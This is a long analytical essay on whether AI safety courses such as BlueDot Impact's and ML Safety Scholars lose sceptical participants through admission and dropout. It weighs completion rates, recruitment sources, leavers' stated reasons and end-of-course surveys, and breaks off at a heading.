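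There are no weekly figures for Harvard and MIT, but many participants had left before weeks seven and eight. Those weeks covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and many participants called them their favourite part. The organisers planned to move technical material earlier so that more people would reach it. This may help, but only people who had stayed that long could choose those weeks as their favourite. Students who found the earlier weeks unconvincing might not have enjoyed the later ones either.

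### What course design seems to change

No provider appears to have assigned people at random to different versions of a course, so the evidence on retention comes from comparing one round with another. This evidence is weak, but some of the differences are large. By Jones's best estimate, only 44 percent of participants in BlueDot's March 2023 course attended the last learning session. A year later, the figure was 30 points higher for a course on the same subject. Better teaching, clearer information about dates and a different intake could all have contributed. The case for worrying about AI had not become that much stronger in a year, so it is risky to treat a completion rate as a measure of how persuasive the arguments are.

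The June 2024 course had one more learning session than the March course, and Jones suspects that this is why attendance at the last learning session was 67 percent in June, down from 71 percent in March. This is plausible because attendance in March dropped by an average of nearly three percentage points a week between the first meeting and the end of the learning phase, so an extra week could account for most of the difference.

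A course's length may considerably affect how many participants finish. If the German winter course lost the same fraction of its remaining participants every week, it lost about 11 percent of them each week. A four-week course with the same weekly loss would end with 64 percent attending instead of 40 percent. ENAIS shortened its winter 2026 round to about four weeks, so a higher completion rate there would not by itself mean that participants found the material more convincing.

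BlueDot Impact's current introductory course could provide a better test, since it offers the same material over five days or five weeks. Exams and new jobs are less likely to interrupt the five-day version. If doubters leave because of the arguments, they should drop out of either version. But people choose their own version, and those who can clear five days in a row may be unusually keen.

For the June round, BlueDot kept people in the same groups when the projects began. It also gave them templates for proposing and writing up a project, weekly goals to report on, and examples of good work. The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 36 to 50 percent. As a proportion of attendance at the last learning session, submissions rose from about half to three-quarters. Jones reports that judges rated 56 percent of the projects as high quality, up from 42 percent. Several things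 changed at once, and Jones does not claim to know which helped.

A compulsory project can also lower a completion rate by adding a requirement that participants may not meet. AIS Collab Germany recommends obligatory projects, mandatory exercises and stricter certificates to make participants more committed. Few people submitted a project when it was optional, so requiring one might at first cause a sharp fall in completions.

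TARA asked each participant for a bond of 150 Australian dollars and paid back 165 dollars to those who finished. Two of the 21 dropped out. The bond may have helped, but TARA also met in person, picked its participants from a larger pool and taught skills that software engineers could use at work. ML Safety Scholars gave people a stronger financial reason to stay, because only graduates received the final stipend and the optional project was worth an extra $500, but it still lost about 40 percent of its students. Many had not believed the warning that the programme would take 30 to 40 hours a week, even though they had ticked a box to accept it.

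Payment can also change who joins. Most ML Safety Scholars graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend, and Woodside thinks at least two other students signed up for the money and planned to plagiarise every assignment. A bond instead discourages people who expect to drop out from applying, so some who would have left a free course in week three never start. If doubters are less willing to put money down, the bond raises the completion rate by filtering them out before they apply, when nobody counts them.

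When BlueDot considered charging for its courses, Jones asked applicants for the highest price they would pay, and their answers ranged from $85 to $2,000. Several promising people, often students and civil servants, said that any fee could keep them out. BlueDot decided not to charge in advance. A refundable bond is easier to afford than a fee, but students still need the money upfront.

Dropout can cause further dropout for practical reasons. In the June course, some discussion groups shrank so much that BlueDot disbanded them and moved the remaining members to other groups. This split people up or changed their meeting times, and participants and facilitators told BlueDot they found it frustrating. BlueDot gave one group and its facilitator little warning and no option to continue, which Jones says was probably a mistake.

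Letting people change groups freely also has a drawback. In the March round, BlueDot received 1,052 requests to switch. Switching let people keep up when their plans changed, but one participant complained of having only two or three regulars in their group. If a few doubters leave such a group and the organisers break it up, its concerned members may quit because their new group meets at a time that does not suit them. The doubters' beliefs would then have led to both sets of departures, even though the people who left might, as a whole, hold much the same beliefs as those who stayed.

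To reduce the burden on participants, the organisers at Harvard and MIT provided food and fitted all the readings into two-hour meetings. About half of the people who enrolled still dropped out, and retention was noticeably worse at MIT than at Harvard. The organisers suggested that this might be because MIT had no office for the group, started later in the term and had fewer friends taking part together, or because its students might dislike reading groups. If friends do help people stay, a doubter with friends in the group may stay in the course longer than a believer who came alone.

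### How many people a filter could have removed

Of the 63 people who attended the German winter course at least once, 33 did not complete it, so the course lost at most 33 doubters after the first session. Organisers would need other evidence to tell how many of the 33 were doubters.

The limit is consistent with very different starting beliefs and dropout patterns. Suppose 27 of the 30 finishers were already concerned about AI when they arrived, and nobody changed their mind. If all 33 leavers were unconvinced, 43 percent of attenders were concerned at the start, and concerned attenders were 12 times as likely to finish as unconvinced ones. If all 33 were concerned, the starting share was 95 percent, and concerned attenders were only 0.45 times as likely to finish. Counting all 118 applicants widens the range for the starting share to between 23 and 97 percent.

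These worst-case bounds assume that every leaver held the same view, which nobody would expect, and they narrow as completion rises. If 74 percent of participants are still present, as in BlueDot's March 2024 course, and 90 percent of them are concerned, then between 67 and 93 percent of the original group were concerned at the start. At TARA, if 17 of the 19 finishers had been concerned at the start, the range would be 81 to 90 percent.

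High retention limits how much dropout can change a group's average concern, but it doesn't guarantee that any doubters remain. If a course admits 80 concerned people and 20 doubters, and 26 people drop out, those 26 could include all 20 doubters. The completion rate would still be 74 percent, but nobody who arrived unconvinced would be in the last discussion.

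## Who applies, who is admitted and who drops out

Course organisers record how applicants heard of a course, what they do for a living and how promising their applications looked. Some of these details are related to what applicants believe. A regular reader of LessWrong is more likely to be worried about AI than someone who clicked on an advertisement, so if doubters tend to drop out, a course should lose a larger share of the people it recruits through advertising. That difference could have other causes, though, because LessWrong readers may also be keener and have a better idea of what the course involves.

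### Where participants come from

Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, traces about 51 percent of applications to BlueDot Impact's March 2024 alignment course, and 60 percent of accepted participants, to a recommendation. Of all those accepted, 20 percent had heard of the course through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long had AI as one of its main concerns. Another 15 percent came through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement and encourages people to work on AI risk. A further 5 percent came through a few related programmes and YouTube channels, and 20 percent gave less specific referrals.

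About 40 percent of participants came through people or organisations that often discuss AI risk, so they had probably heard the argument for it before the first reading. A referral doesn't prove that someone was already worried, because some people recommend a course to sceptical friends to try to change their minds.

ML Safety Scholars, the intensive 2022 summer programme, recruited from an even narrower pool. Woodside advertised it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and through the movement's local groups and online courses. More than 450 people applied for just over 100 places. Of the 63 graduates, 90 percent already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety before the programme, 66 percent had read a book on AI safety, and 29 percent had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group.

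Dropout probably didn't produce these percentages, although they describe only people who finished. Woodside describes the students admitted without a background in effective altruism as a small group, but they would have made up almost half of the intake if all 41 dropouts had been among them.

### How admission narrows the range of views

BlueDot accepted 63 percent of applicants who had heard of the March course through LessWrong and 58 percent of those who had heard of it through 80,000 Hours, but 14 percent of those who had heard of it through LinkedIn advertisements. Assessors relied mainly on three open questions about the applicant's background and plans, and leaned slightly towards professionals. They did not score applicants on how they had heard of the course. Jones suspects that the LessWrong and 80,000 Hours applicants were accepted more often because they were more likely to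 share BlueDot's framing of AI safety and had thought about how they could contribute.

Sharing the organisers' framing, which is close to sharing their belief, can't have been enough to get in. BlueDot accepted only 15 percent of applicants from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel whose videos often explain the dangers of AI. These applicants were presumably more worried about AI than those from LinkedIn, but they were accepted at almost the same rate.

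The reasons for rejection in the next round were similarly mixed. According to BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications*, 54 percent of the rejected applicants for June 2024 were too vague about how they would use the course to do good, and 35 percent had misunderstood its focus. A language model sorted the rejected applications into these categories afterwards, and staff checked a sample. Those who had misunderstood the focus included people who wanted to apply existing safety methods at work or move into AI policy, and who may be as worried about catastrophe as anyone.

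One of BlueDot's invented examples comes closer to a test of belief. A data scientist who wants to remove racial bias from credit models is a "moderate fit". BlueDot would probably accept them if their technical skills were strong, but it gives places first to people focused on catastrophic risks. Another invented applicant, whom BlueDot presents as strong, has not yet decided whether to work on global poverty or on preventing an AI catastrophe. BlueDot is therefore open to people who are undecided about their careers, and perhaps to some who are unsure about the danger.

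Opinions about AI risk also predict selection later in the same career path. MATS is a research fellowship that many people apply to after an introductory course. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of about 2,200 applications for summer 2026, compares how applicants ordered a list of AI risks with a reference ordering. Research teams ranked 15.1 percent of the fifth of applicants closest to the reference as candidates they might take, and 3.8 percent of the fifth furthest from it. How many kinds of AI safety activity applicants listed hardly predicted success. A close match may show that an applicant knows what the field thinks rather than agrees with it, but either way research teams seldom ranked people with unusual priorities.

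A rough calculation shows that such selection can leave dropout with little further effect on the group's mix of beliefs. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them concerned about catastrophic risk from AI and half unconvinced. If BlueDot accepted the concerned at the rate for LessWrong applicants and the unconvinced at the rate for LinkedIn applicants, it would admit 315 concerned people and 70 unconvinced people. The concerned share would rise from 50 to 82 percent before the first session. If 7 percent of the concerned and 33 percent of the unconvinced then dropped out, the lowest and highest rates for any recruitment source in that round, the concerned share would rise another 4 points, to 86 percent. The same dropout rates would have added 8 points in a group that started evenly split.

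The example is exaggerated, since some LessWrong readers are sceptics and some people who click on advertisements are worried about AI. But it illustrates how admission can change the mix of views far more than dropout does. A discussion group of eight drawn from this intake would start with only one or two doubters.

Some activities in BlueDot's March course asked participants to vote on where they stood on various issues. BlueDot noticed that the groups that tried these out agreed "probably too much", so Jones looked for more controversial statements. Most participants were still attending at that stage, so admission or early persuasion is a likelier cause of the agreement on those questions than dropout.

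Some people who did not share BlueDot's priorities were still admitted and stayed. Jones's review of the June course describes participants' failure to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks as a common problem. BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews* also mentions people who misunderstood what the alignment course was about but continued because they found it interesting. These cases are evidence against the idea that only people with certain beliefs get in and stay, but they don't show whether such people were less likely to stay than others.

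Dropout probably had more to filter in the courses run by AIS Collab Germany, which admitted almost everyone. About half of those who answered its winter 2023 survey said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. Just over half of the people who attended at least once did not complete that course. This is what a belief filter would produce in a mixed intake, but easy admission also lets in people with little time or only a passing interest. (Only about 18 of the 63 people who had attended answered the survey, so the intake may have contained fewer newcomers than it suggests.)

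### Dropout by recruitment source

BlueDot's March 2024 records provide the most useful comparison of people who dropped out with those who stayed, because they show dropout by how participants heard about the course.

| How participants heard of the course | Applicants accepted | Participants who dropped out | Participants who missed at most one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | Not given | Not given |
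| 80,000 Hours | 58% | Not given | Not given |
| Search engines | About average | 7% | Not given |
| Rational Animations | 15% | 9% | 45% |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| All participants | Not given | 17% | 30% |

The contrast between Rational Animations and LinkedIn is the best evidence here that dropout depends on beliefs. Admission was about equally strict for both groups, so it doesn't explain why people from LinkedIn left so much more often. People who came from Rational Animations had already heard a case for worrying about AI in its videos and liked it enough to apply for a course, while many who came from the LinkedIn advertisement had probably never heard one.

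But few people on the course came from LinkedIn advertisements, and Jones does not say how many. The percentages would fit a group of six in which two dropped out. If everyone had the same 17 percent chance of leaving, a group of six would lose at least two people about 27 percent of the time. The LinkedIn group also had a slightly larger share of highly engaged participants than the course as a whole, which is odd if the group was mostly people losing faith in the subject.

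People who found the course through a search engine had the lowest dropout rate of any source, at 7 percent. This is harder to explain by belief. If concern about AI kept people in the course, those who came from LessWrong, 80,000 Hours or effective altruism should have had the lowest rate. Jones gives no separate rates for these groups, but none can be below 7 percent.

The course's average dropout rate of 17 percent suggests that at least about 10 percent of referred participants dropped out. That would be their rate if everyone who came neither through a referral nor through a search engine dropped out at the LinkedIn rate of 33 percent, the highest recorded. The true rate for referred participants was probably higher, because it is unlikely that every other source did as badly as LinkedIn.

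Differences in belief are probably not the only reason dropout rates varied between recruitment sources. Suppose that 90 percent of the Rational Animations viewers and half of the LinkedIn group were concerned about AI, and that nothing else affected who left. The recorded dropout rates would then imply that 3 percent of concerned participants and 63 percent of unconvinced ones left. They would also imply that only about 7 percent of the people from search engines were unconvinced, compared with at least 11 percent of those who came on a recommendation. It would be surprising if people who found the course through a search engine were more convinced than those referred by effective altruists and 80,000 Hours.

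A simpler explanation is that people who search for a course already want to take one and are likely to find out what it involves. One participant told BlueDot that they had read the curriculum and most of the website before applying, then searched for the organisation's name and found a favourable discussion on Reddit. Someone who checks this carefully is unlikely to be unpleasantly surprised early in the course, whatever they think about AI. Someone who applies after seeing an advertisement may know much less about the workload or the subject.

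The quality of the advertising also matters. For the June round, BlueDot used new advertisements on LinkedIn, and Jones reports a cost of £75.83 per application and £227.59 per accepted application. This implies that BlueDot accepted about a third of these applicants, up from 14 percent in March. The views of LinkedIn users are unlikely to have changed that much in a few months. The new advertisements and clearer guidance for applicants probably brought in better applications, so acceptance rates can be a poor guide to applicants' beliefs, even when comparing rounds that recruited from the same source.

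Sorting people by source is also unreliable. *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* (Jones, 2024) describes a survey of 125 later applicants who had named LinkedIn without giving details. Of the 51 who replied, 26 had seen a post by someone else and 15 had seen an advertisement or one of BlueDot's own posts. A post by a friend who enjoyed the course is closer to a recommendation than to an advertisement. If BlueDot miscategorised some such people in March, the true gap between sources could be larger or smaller than the recorded one.

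It is also unclear what counted as dropping out. The average dropout rate was 17 percent, yet 26 percent of participants missed the last learning session. Some may have missed only that session and others stopped coming without telling anyone. A few recorded dropouts may be people BlueDot's attendance software removed by mistake. If doubters tend to leave without notice while busy people email to withdraw, the 17 percent figure would exclude many of the doubters, whose departures matter most here.

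### Application ratings and career stage

BlueDot rated applications from "strong no" to "strong yes" and usually accepted applicants with the two highest ratings and some of the neutral ones. On the March course, 28 percent of participants rated "strong yes" missed at most one session, compared with 30 percent of the rest, and 14 percent submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12 percent of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

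Jones suggests that two effects on attendance cancelled out. The strongest applicants were often more eager to learn and had clearer plans, but many held senior jobs and had less time. Facilitators singled out 11 percent of them as especially promising, compared with 5 percent of the others, so the ratings measured something real, but they didn't predict attendance. If commitment to AI safety were the main thing keeping people in the course, the applicants who showed the most commitment should have missed fewer sessions than the others.

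This is only weak evidence against belief-dependent dropout, because the comparison leaves out everyone BlueDot rejected. Yale's student effective altruism group had the same problem with its introductory fellowship. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, the organisers report that the correlation between interview scores and later involvement in the group was never above 0.10 across four intakes (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A reader pointed out that height hardly predicts how much professional basketball players earn because teams have already chosen tall people, an effect statisticians call range restriction. The organisers replied that they had rejected few applicants in some semesters, but that their samples were too small to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

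If BlueDot had already rejected most doubters, a "strong yes" rating would mainly separate very committed people from fairly committed ones, and the ratings would be weak evidence of how doubters behave in week four.

Differences by career stage are easier to interpret. Professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions of the March course and undergraduates 5.9. Among people who came at least once, the averages were 8.5 for professionals and 7.6 for undergraduates. These figures imply that about 11 percent of professionals and 22 percent of undergraduates never came, and that this difference accounts for roughly half of the attendance gap.

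Professionals tend to have regular hours, whereas students' timetables change from week to week and term to term. Jones also thinks a professional who signs up for an online course may be more serious about it and more practised at turning up on time. School pupils had the worst attendance, at 4.5 sessions on average, even though BlueDot set them a very high bar and tried to choose committed ones. Undergraduates also attended BlueDot's pandemics course poorly. Doubts about AI can't explain that, so the pattern is good evidence that ordinary circumstances cause much of the difference in attendance.

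BlueDot used these results to decide whom to admit next. Jones planned to favour doctoral students, who had produced the most high-quality projects, keep favouring professionals, and give undergraduates lower priority. This should reduce dropout in later rounds, but if some of the people who left earlier were unconvinced, the new criteria will exclude people like them at admission instead.

### Gender and earlier study in ML Safety Scholars

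Woodside used a regression to estimate how each of several factors related to dropout while holding the others fixed. The factors included earlier courses in mathematics and machine learning, whether the student lived in the United States, gender, application scores, and whether the student had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. Only gender had a statistically significant relationship with dropout. Women were more likely to leave, with an odds ratio of 5.5 (80 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 12).

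An odds ratio is one group's odds (here, leavers divided by stayers) divided by another's. Woodside's other figures imply that about 18 of 30 women dropped out, giving odds of 1.5, and about 23 of the 74 other students, giving odds of 0.45. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.3. The regression probably produced a higher figure because it compared women with men who were similar in other ways. About 60 percent of the women dropped out, roughly twice the rate for everyone else, so neither ratio means that women were several times as likely to leave.

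If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an 80 percent confidence interval each time, about 80 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. Most researchers report 95 percent intervals, which are wider. Here, a 95 percent interval would run from about 1.7 to 18. So women very probably did drop out more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Woodside also guessed the students' gender, because the programme did not ask everyone for it until the final survey.

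The reading-group result bears more directly on belief. If belief strongly affects who drops out, people who had already finished one AI safety course should have been more likely to finish another, since they had stayed through the arguments once. Woodside found no significant sign of this. But if the estimate for reading groups was about as uncertain as the one for gender, the analysis could have missed a doubling of the odds of finishing. The programme was also poorly suited to detecting the effect, because it spent its first five weeks mainly on machine learning, and students could fall behind on programming assignments before they reached the main safety course.

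Woodside found that women more often cited other commitments or personal, family and health reasons for dropping out, which have no obvious link to their views on AI. Dropout for these reasons would still change the mix of beliefs if the women who left thought differently about AI from the men who stayed. Among graduates, Woodside found no significant relationship between gender and putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 50 percent. But only about 12 graduates were women, so the survey could have detected only a very large difference.

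## What leavers, finishers and organisers say

Attendance records show when people left but not why. Some organisers have asked leavers for their reasons, and the fullest published list comes from ML Safety Scholars, an intensive summer programme held in 2022. The reasons Woodside gives for the 41 people who dropped out do not include disagreement with the arguments about AI.

| Reason for leaving | People |
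|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 |
| Content harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Had plagiarised | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or made contact | 4 |
| Work or school | 3 |
| Confused by what staff had told them about expectations | 2 |
| Unspecified | 6 |

The numbers add up to 56 because some people had more than one reason. A few of the entries must be the organisers' own descriptions, since people who never made contact can't have given a reason.

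### How many doubters the list could hide

Three categories are vague enough to include people who left because they were unconvinced: the 12 who wanted to spend time on other things, the six with no specified reason and the four who never made contact. If nobody is in more than one of these, as many as 22 people, or 54 percent of the dropouts, could have been unconvinced, even if every specific reason given was the real one.

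The true number is probably much lower. The four who never made contact had hardly started, so any doubts they had must have predated the course. Excluding them lowers the maximum to 18. Most people who say they want their summer back are also presumably giving their real reason.

Even an honest answer of this kind can depend on what the leaver believes about AI, though. Suppose two students both find the work exhausting and both have a chance to go travelling. The one who thinks AI might kill everyone has a stronger reason to keep studying than the one who thinks the danger is exaggerated. If the second student leaves and says they wanted to do other things, the answer is true but omits their doubts about the danger. To detect those doubts, an organiser would have to ask leavers what they thought of the arguments as well as why they left.

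The reason a student gives for leaving may also be only the latest of several causes. Woodside was at first reluctant to extend deadlines except for reasons such as illness. Some students who fell behind asked anyway and nearly always got more time. Others plagiarised, and Woodside suspects that some dropped out because they assumed they wouldn't get an extension. Some of the eight plagiarism cases may therefore have begun with trouble with the workload. Similarly, a student who lost faith in the subject could have stopped studying, fallen behind and then truthfully complained that the assignments took too long.

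Woodside also asked the dropouts for feedback, and their answers were much like everyone else's. Many wanted less work, and some suggested a lighter track for people with other commitments. This is some evidence against a large hidden group of doubters, who might be expected to complain about the readings. Woodside came to think that the programme should have included more counterarguments, such as those of the researcher Katja Grace, but does not say that any dropout asked for them.

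The absence of complaints is stronger evidence the more candid people are with the person who runs the course. Suppose ten of the 41 left because of the arguments. If each had a 50 percent chance of saying so, the chance that all ten would keep quiet is about one in a thousand. If each had a 10 percent chance, it is about 35 percent. The list is therefore good evidence that not many outspoken doubters left, but it could easily have missed quiet ones.

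### What organisers blame

The organisers at Harvard and MIT mostly blamed practical problems, such as MIT's late start and lack of an office, but offered these explanations as guesses. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, Harvard's groups met mostly in the organisers' office, while MIT's moved between classrooms.

These are sensible explanations for the gap between the two universities, but they are less useful for explaining why so many people left overall. Both programmes used the same curriculum, so if its arguments had put off a quarter of the students at each, comparing the two would not have revealed it.

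Students at both universities reached the popular technical material only in week seven, and the wait could have affected doubters more than believers. The organisers had deliberately advertised the course as a set of interesting technical problems, with less emphasis on its moral importance, which probably attracted some students who liked the puzzles but had no strong view about the danger. These students had much less reason than worried ones to sit through six weeks of other material first. If any of them left because of the wait, the organisers could correctly blame the order of the syllabus, but the group would still have lost unconvinced members.

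Both reviews concentrate on what organisers can change before the next round, because that is their purpose. An organiser can rent an office or clarify the deadlines, but has a harder time knowing what to do about a participant who thinks the whole subject is mistaken.

The way organisers collect reasons may also discourage this kind of answer. In August 2026, a facilitator wrote on BlueDot Impact's blog that they now ask participants who arrive without having done the reading to reschedule. Participants are also asked to send a message explaining what got in the way and whether BlueDot could change anything to help. This is a good way to find out about a broken link or an unrealistic reading time, but the message goes to the facilitator under the participant's name, and someone who found the first readings silly can say they were busy.

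### The critic who got no answer

The best-known complaint that introductory programmes drive away sceptics is about student effective altruism groups rather than AI safety courses. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (Theo Hawking, 2022) explains why Hawking and several friends did not become effective altruists. The groups' introductory fellowships have a similar format to AI safety courses but cover AI alongside topics such as global poverty.

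One friend attended such a fellowship at another university. In the first session, the organisers set out the basic arguments and invited criticism, and he offered some. They thanked him but, by his account, had no satisfying reply. They then built on the claims he had disputed and never came back to his objections.

Hawking uses two invented students to explain what this could do to a group. Alice has met communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and many other people with a grand theory. She knows she can't always answer a clever argument on the spot, so she suspends judgement and questions the assumptions. The facilitators thank her and carry on, which leaves her unimpressed. Bob arrived at university feeling aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do with his life. The same session amazes him, partly because he wants what he hears to be true.

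An organiser who hopes to produce committed members will find Bob more rewarding to talk to. Hawking accepts that favouring Bob may be right in a particular case, but worries that many such choices could gradually fill the movement with people like Bob.

Alice is harder to persuade than Bob, but she is not a committed disbeliever when she arrives, and the two might give the same opinion of AI risk on an application form. If people like her leave, the remaining members will be worse at spotting bad arguments, and no survey of their beliefs would show this.

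Hawking also doubts that organisers would hear about the problem. If someone comes to an introductory talk and never returns, the organisers seldom learn why. Even if they ask, the person has no obligation to explain and may give whatever answer ends the conversation fastest. People are especially unlikely to say that a group seemed too zealous. Hawking suggests offering pizza to people who left a fellowship in exchange for their feedback.

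This evidence is thin. Hawking describes five people, including the author, and only one is said to have attended a fellowship. Another went to an introductory talk, and the other three were put off earlier or never found a suitable event. Hawking doesn't say whether the friend whose criticisms went unanswered dropped out or finished, so the friend may have finished and remained unconvinced.

### Replies to Hawking

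One commenter under the essay called Alice and Bob "the merest speculation" and proposed Cindy, an independent-minded sceptic who finds the group attractive, and Dennis, an aimless believer who joins some other society. The objection is fair, because effective altruism groups advertise themselves as places for careful argument, which should appeal to people who enjoy finding flaws. Neither story is better supported than the other without a count of the Alices and Cindys who start and finish.

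Another reader disagreed with Hawking about what the organisers had done wrong, and thought their problem was that they were unpersuasive. Critical people may not mind someone trying to persuade them if that person can answer their objections. If so, better-informed facilitators should keep more doubters. At Harvard and MIT, all but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, yet more than half of the people in the introductory groups left. The facilitators' expertise may still have helped to keep doubters in particular.

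A member of the Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups, offered a more ordinary explanation for the neglect of people like Alice. Most group leaders are students who can spare a few hours a week, and talking to people who already agree takes less time and patience. In this commenter's experience, organisers were too stretched to pursue any target very hard. Whichever explanation is right, people like Alice leave without an answer.

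Other commenters thought some of these losses were unavoidable, because a group that honestly says humanity's future is at stake, and that people should consider changing careers as a result, will alienate someone. However well it makes the case, some promising people will feel that nobody took their objection seriously. The commenters are surely right, but their view implies that some people leave because of the message.

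Several commenters recognised the problem from their own groups. One former facilitator worried that they had also failed to return to disputed assumptions. Another reader thought the failure would be especially harmful to AI safety, because a newcomer who can raise a sensible objection within minutes of hearing an argument might do good safety research.

Perhaps the most useful reply came from a commenter involved with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The commenter complained that people in the movement often mistake their friends' opinions for public opinion, and wanted proper data on how people respond to effective altruism. The same criticism applies to Hawking's friends and to the organisers who found their stories implausible.

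Some newer programmes make room for objections in a more organised way. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes a four-day residential experiment in Berkeley in 2026, in which 24 participants debated assigned positions. Assigning positions ensures that somebody argues the unpopular side, even if the doubters are shy or have already left. But a convinced participant may not think of the objection a sceptic would have made, and the organisers can't tell from the debate who believes what.

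### Who writes about the courses

No first-person account by someone who left an AI safety course in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. The recent accounts come from people who stayed. A software engineer's *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* recommends the course to anyone interested in the subject and credits its unit on interpretability with changing what the writer works on. *Reflections on Lens Academy* describes six weeks on an introductory course built around a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the comments, the founder of Lens Academy welcomed the write-up and called the book a relatively compelling introduction to the case that AI could take over.

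This imbalance would exist even if nobody left because of the arguments. A finisher has something to write about and may want future employers to see it, while a person who stopped after two weeks has little to report. The silence of leavers is therefore weak evidence about why they left. But anyone who tries to judge a course by reading about it online will mostly hear from people who liked it enough to finish.

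### Doubters who stay

Some unconvinced people stay. Jones reported that participants in BlueDot's June 2024 course commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, based on interviews with many participants, conversations with facilitators, and submitted projects. Most of those interviewed could explain the main technical ideas, so they had learned the material without necessarily sharing the worry behind it.

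"Fail to grasp" is an organiser's phrase, and it could cover both people who missed the argument and people who understood it and disagreed. Some facilitators told BlueDot that the course did not make its focus on catastrophe clear enough. Jones agreed and mainly blamed the second session, whose readings also got the lowest ratings. Participants who never saw the argument stated clearly had little to reject, which may have made it easier for them to stay. BlueDot now sends people who haven't thought seriously about the risks to a two-hour course first (BlueDot Impact, 2026), so its earlier intake may also have been more mixed.

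An organiser at the University of Southern California reported something similar in a comment on the Harvard and MIT update. After the AI safety group's first term, a "good chunk" of its members were still not convinced that AGI threatens human survival this century. Members could doubt this and still think AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, so some may have been worried about AI in other ways. The organiser didn't say how many of them had finished the introductory programme.

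The group had used readings from AGI Safety Fundamentals and coding assignments from ML Safety Scholars, and participants had preferred the assignments. Practical work may have given doubters a reason to keep coming. The organiser planned to add more discussion of the case for existential risk the next term. This might have persuaded some doubters or bored them into leaving, and either would have raised the average level of concern about existential risk among the finishers.

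Some people finish a course without hearing much of the debate about AI risk. Clifford, who had recently completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for other participants' reflections. One said the course had been worth the time but contained little for or against the idea that AI is an existential risk, so it "didn't change my mind much". Another wished for more counterarguments. Neither comment proves that its writer was unconvinced, because people who arrive worried don't need to change their minds. But the comments suggest that some participants valued the course as an introduction to the field, whatever they thought of the case for entering it.

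Doubters who stay may be hard to recognise. A data scientist from Finland who took AGI Safety Fundamentals had spent several years telling friends that they didn't know enough about AI safety to have an opinion, or weren't talented enough to work on it. They later recognised both as ways of avoiding the question. During the course they talked more each week but increasingly acted as if they were comfortable in the field, and felt relieved after each meeting that nobody had noticed. A facilitator could easily have counted this person as a success. If they had dropped out and said that the material was too difficult, an organiser would have had no reason to suspect another reason for leaving.

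Others turn sceptical only later. Another participant in AGI Safety Fundamentals found the arguments confusing but gave them the benefit of the doubt, assuming the gaps were in their own knowledge. After studying AI further, they concluded that the case for existential risk did not hold up and had come to resemble a religious belief. They recalled that their discussion group had ended with more questions than answers, yet some of its members went on to look for work or funding in AI safety. A survey in the last week might have found the group broadly open to the idea, with no sign of how much their views would later diverge.

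Organisers can also narrow the range of views after a course has ended. In the last week of an introductory effective altruism fellowship at Columbia University, a facilitator asked the five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. Two said global health, two said AI safety and one said climate change. The facilitator encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and more advanced fellowships, although neither had a background in AI, and did not follow up with the other three. Those three may still have thought AI was dangerous, since a person can believe that and consider another problem more pressing.

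## End-of-course surveys and the people missing from them

Only two AI safety courses, the 2021 online round of AGI Safety Fundamentals and ML Safety Scholars in 2022, appear to have published figures on how participants' opinions of the danger from AI changed. Both surveyed participants only at the end, and those participants had signed up before ChatGPT made AI an everyday topic.

### What finishers said

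The Cambridge organisers of the 2021 course gave participants a feedback form after the discussions ended in August. By mid-November, 83 of the 168 people admitted had filled it in. Asked whether their perception of the risk from future AI systems had changed during the programme, 42 percent said they were more concerned, 49 percent reported no change, 5 percent were less concerned and 4 percent were unsure. If all 83 answered this question, about 35 people became more concerned and four became less concerned.

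Some who became more worried had learned of more ways AI could go wrong. Others had noticed how few people work on the problem, or had seen few concrete paths to safety. Those who became less worried generally felt they understood the subject better, but they had also discovered how much researchers disagree.

The form also asked how likely participants were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. The average rose from 57.5 percent to 68 percent, an increase of about ten percentage points that the organisers call 10 percent. The starting figure is high for an introductory course, which suggests that many respondents already took the danger seriously before the course.

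All 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars answered its final survey. Woodside reports that 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said a less important one. The other 18 presumably hadn't changed their minds. A student could call the problem more important without having become more afraid of AI, for instance because the research looked more useful than they had expected.

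Other courses have asked about careers or motivation instead. All 19 people who finished TARA, the Australian course in technical skills, answered its final survey, and 15 were more motivated to work in AI safety than before. One was less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was difficult. That difficulty may not have affected their view of the danger.

AIS Collab Germany got about 18 answers from the 63 people who attended its winter 2023 course at least once, and about eight from the 60 who attended in summer 2024. In both rounds, about a quarter of respondents expressed interest in an AI safety career, which in summer 2024 meant about two people. The organisers acknowledge that so few answers make the results less representative, and call them "indicative rather than definitive".

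BlueDot Impact does not appear to have published figures on changes in belief. According to its review of its June 2024 course, the organisation's real aim is to get more people to do useful work, which is slow and difficult to measure. BlueDot therefore tracks attendance, ratings of the readings, how well participants feel they understand the material, and the number and quality of projects.

Even the two belief surveys don't measure how many unconvinced people became convinced. Someone who went from thinking a catastrophe likely to thinking it very likely would count as more concerned, while someone who was already terrified would probably report no change. Some of the 35 people who became more worried in 2021 may have been unconvinced at the start, and one participant wrote that without the programme they would probably not have taken AI safety seriously. But the published results don't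 show how many others started out unconvinced.

### Worst-case bounds

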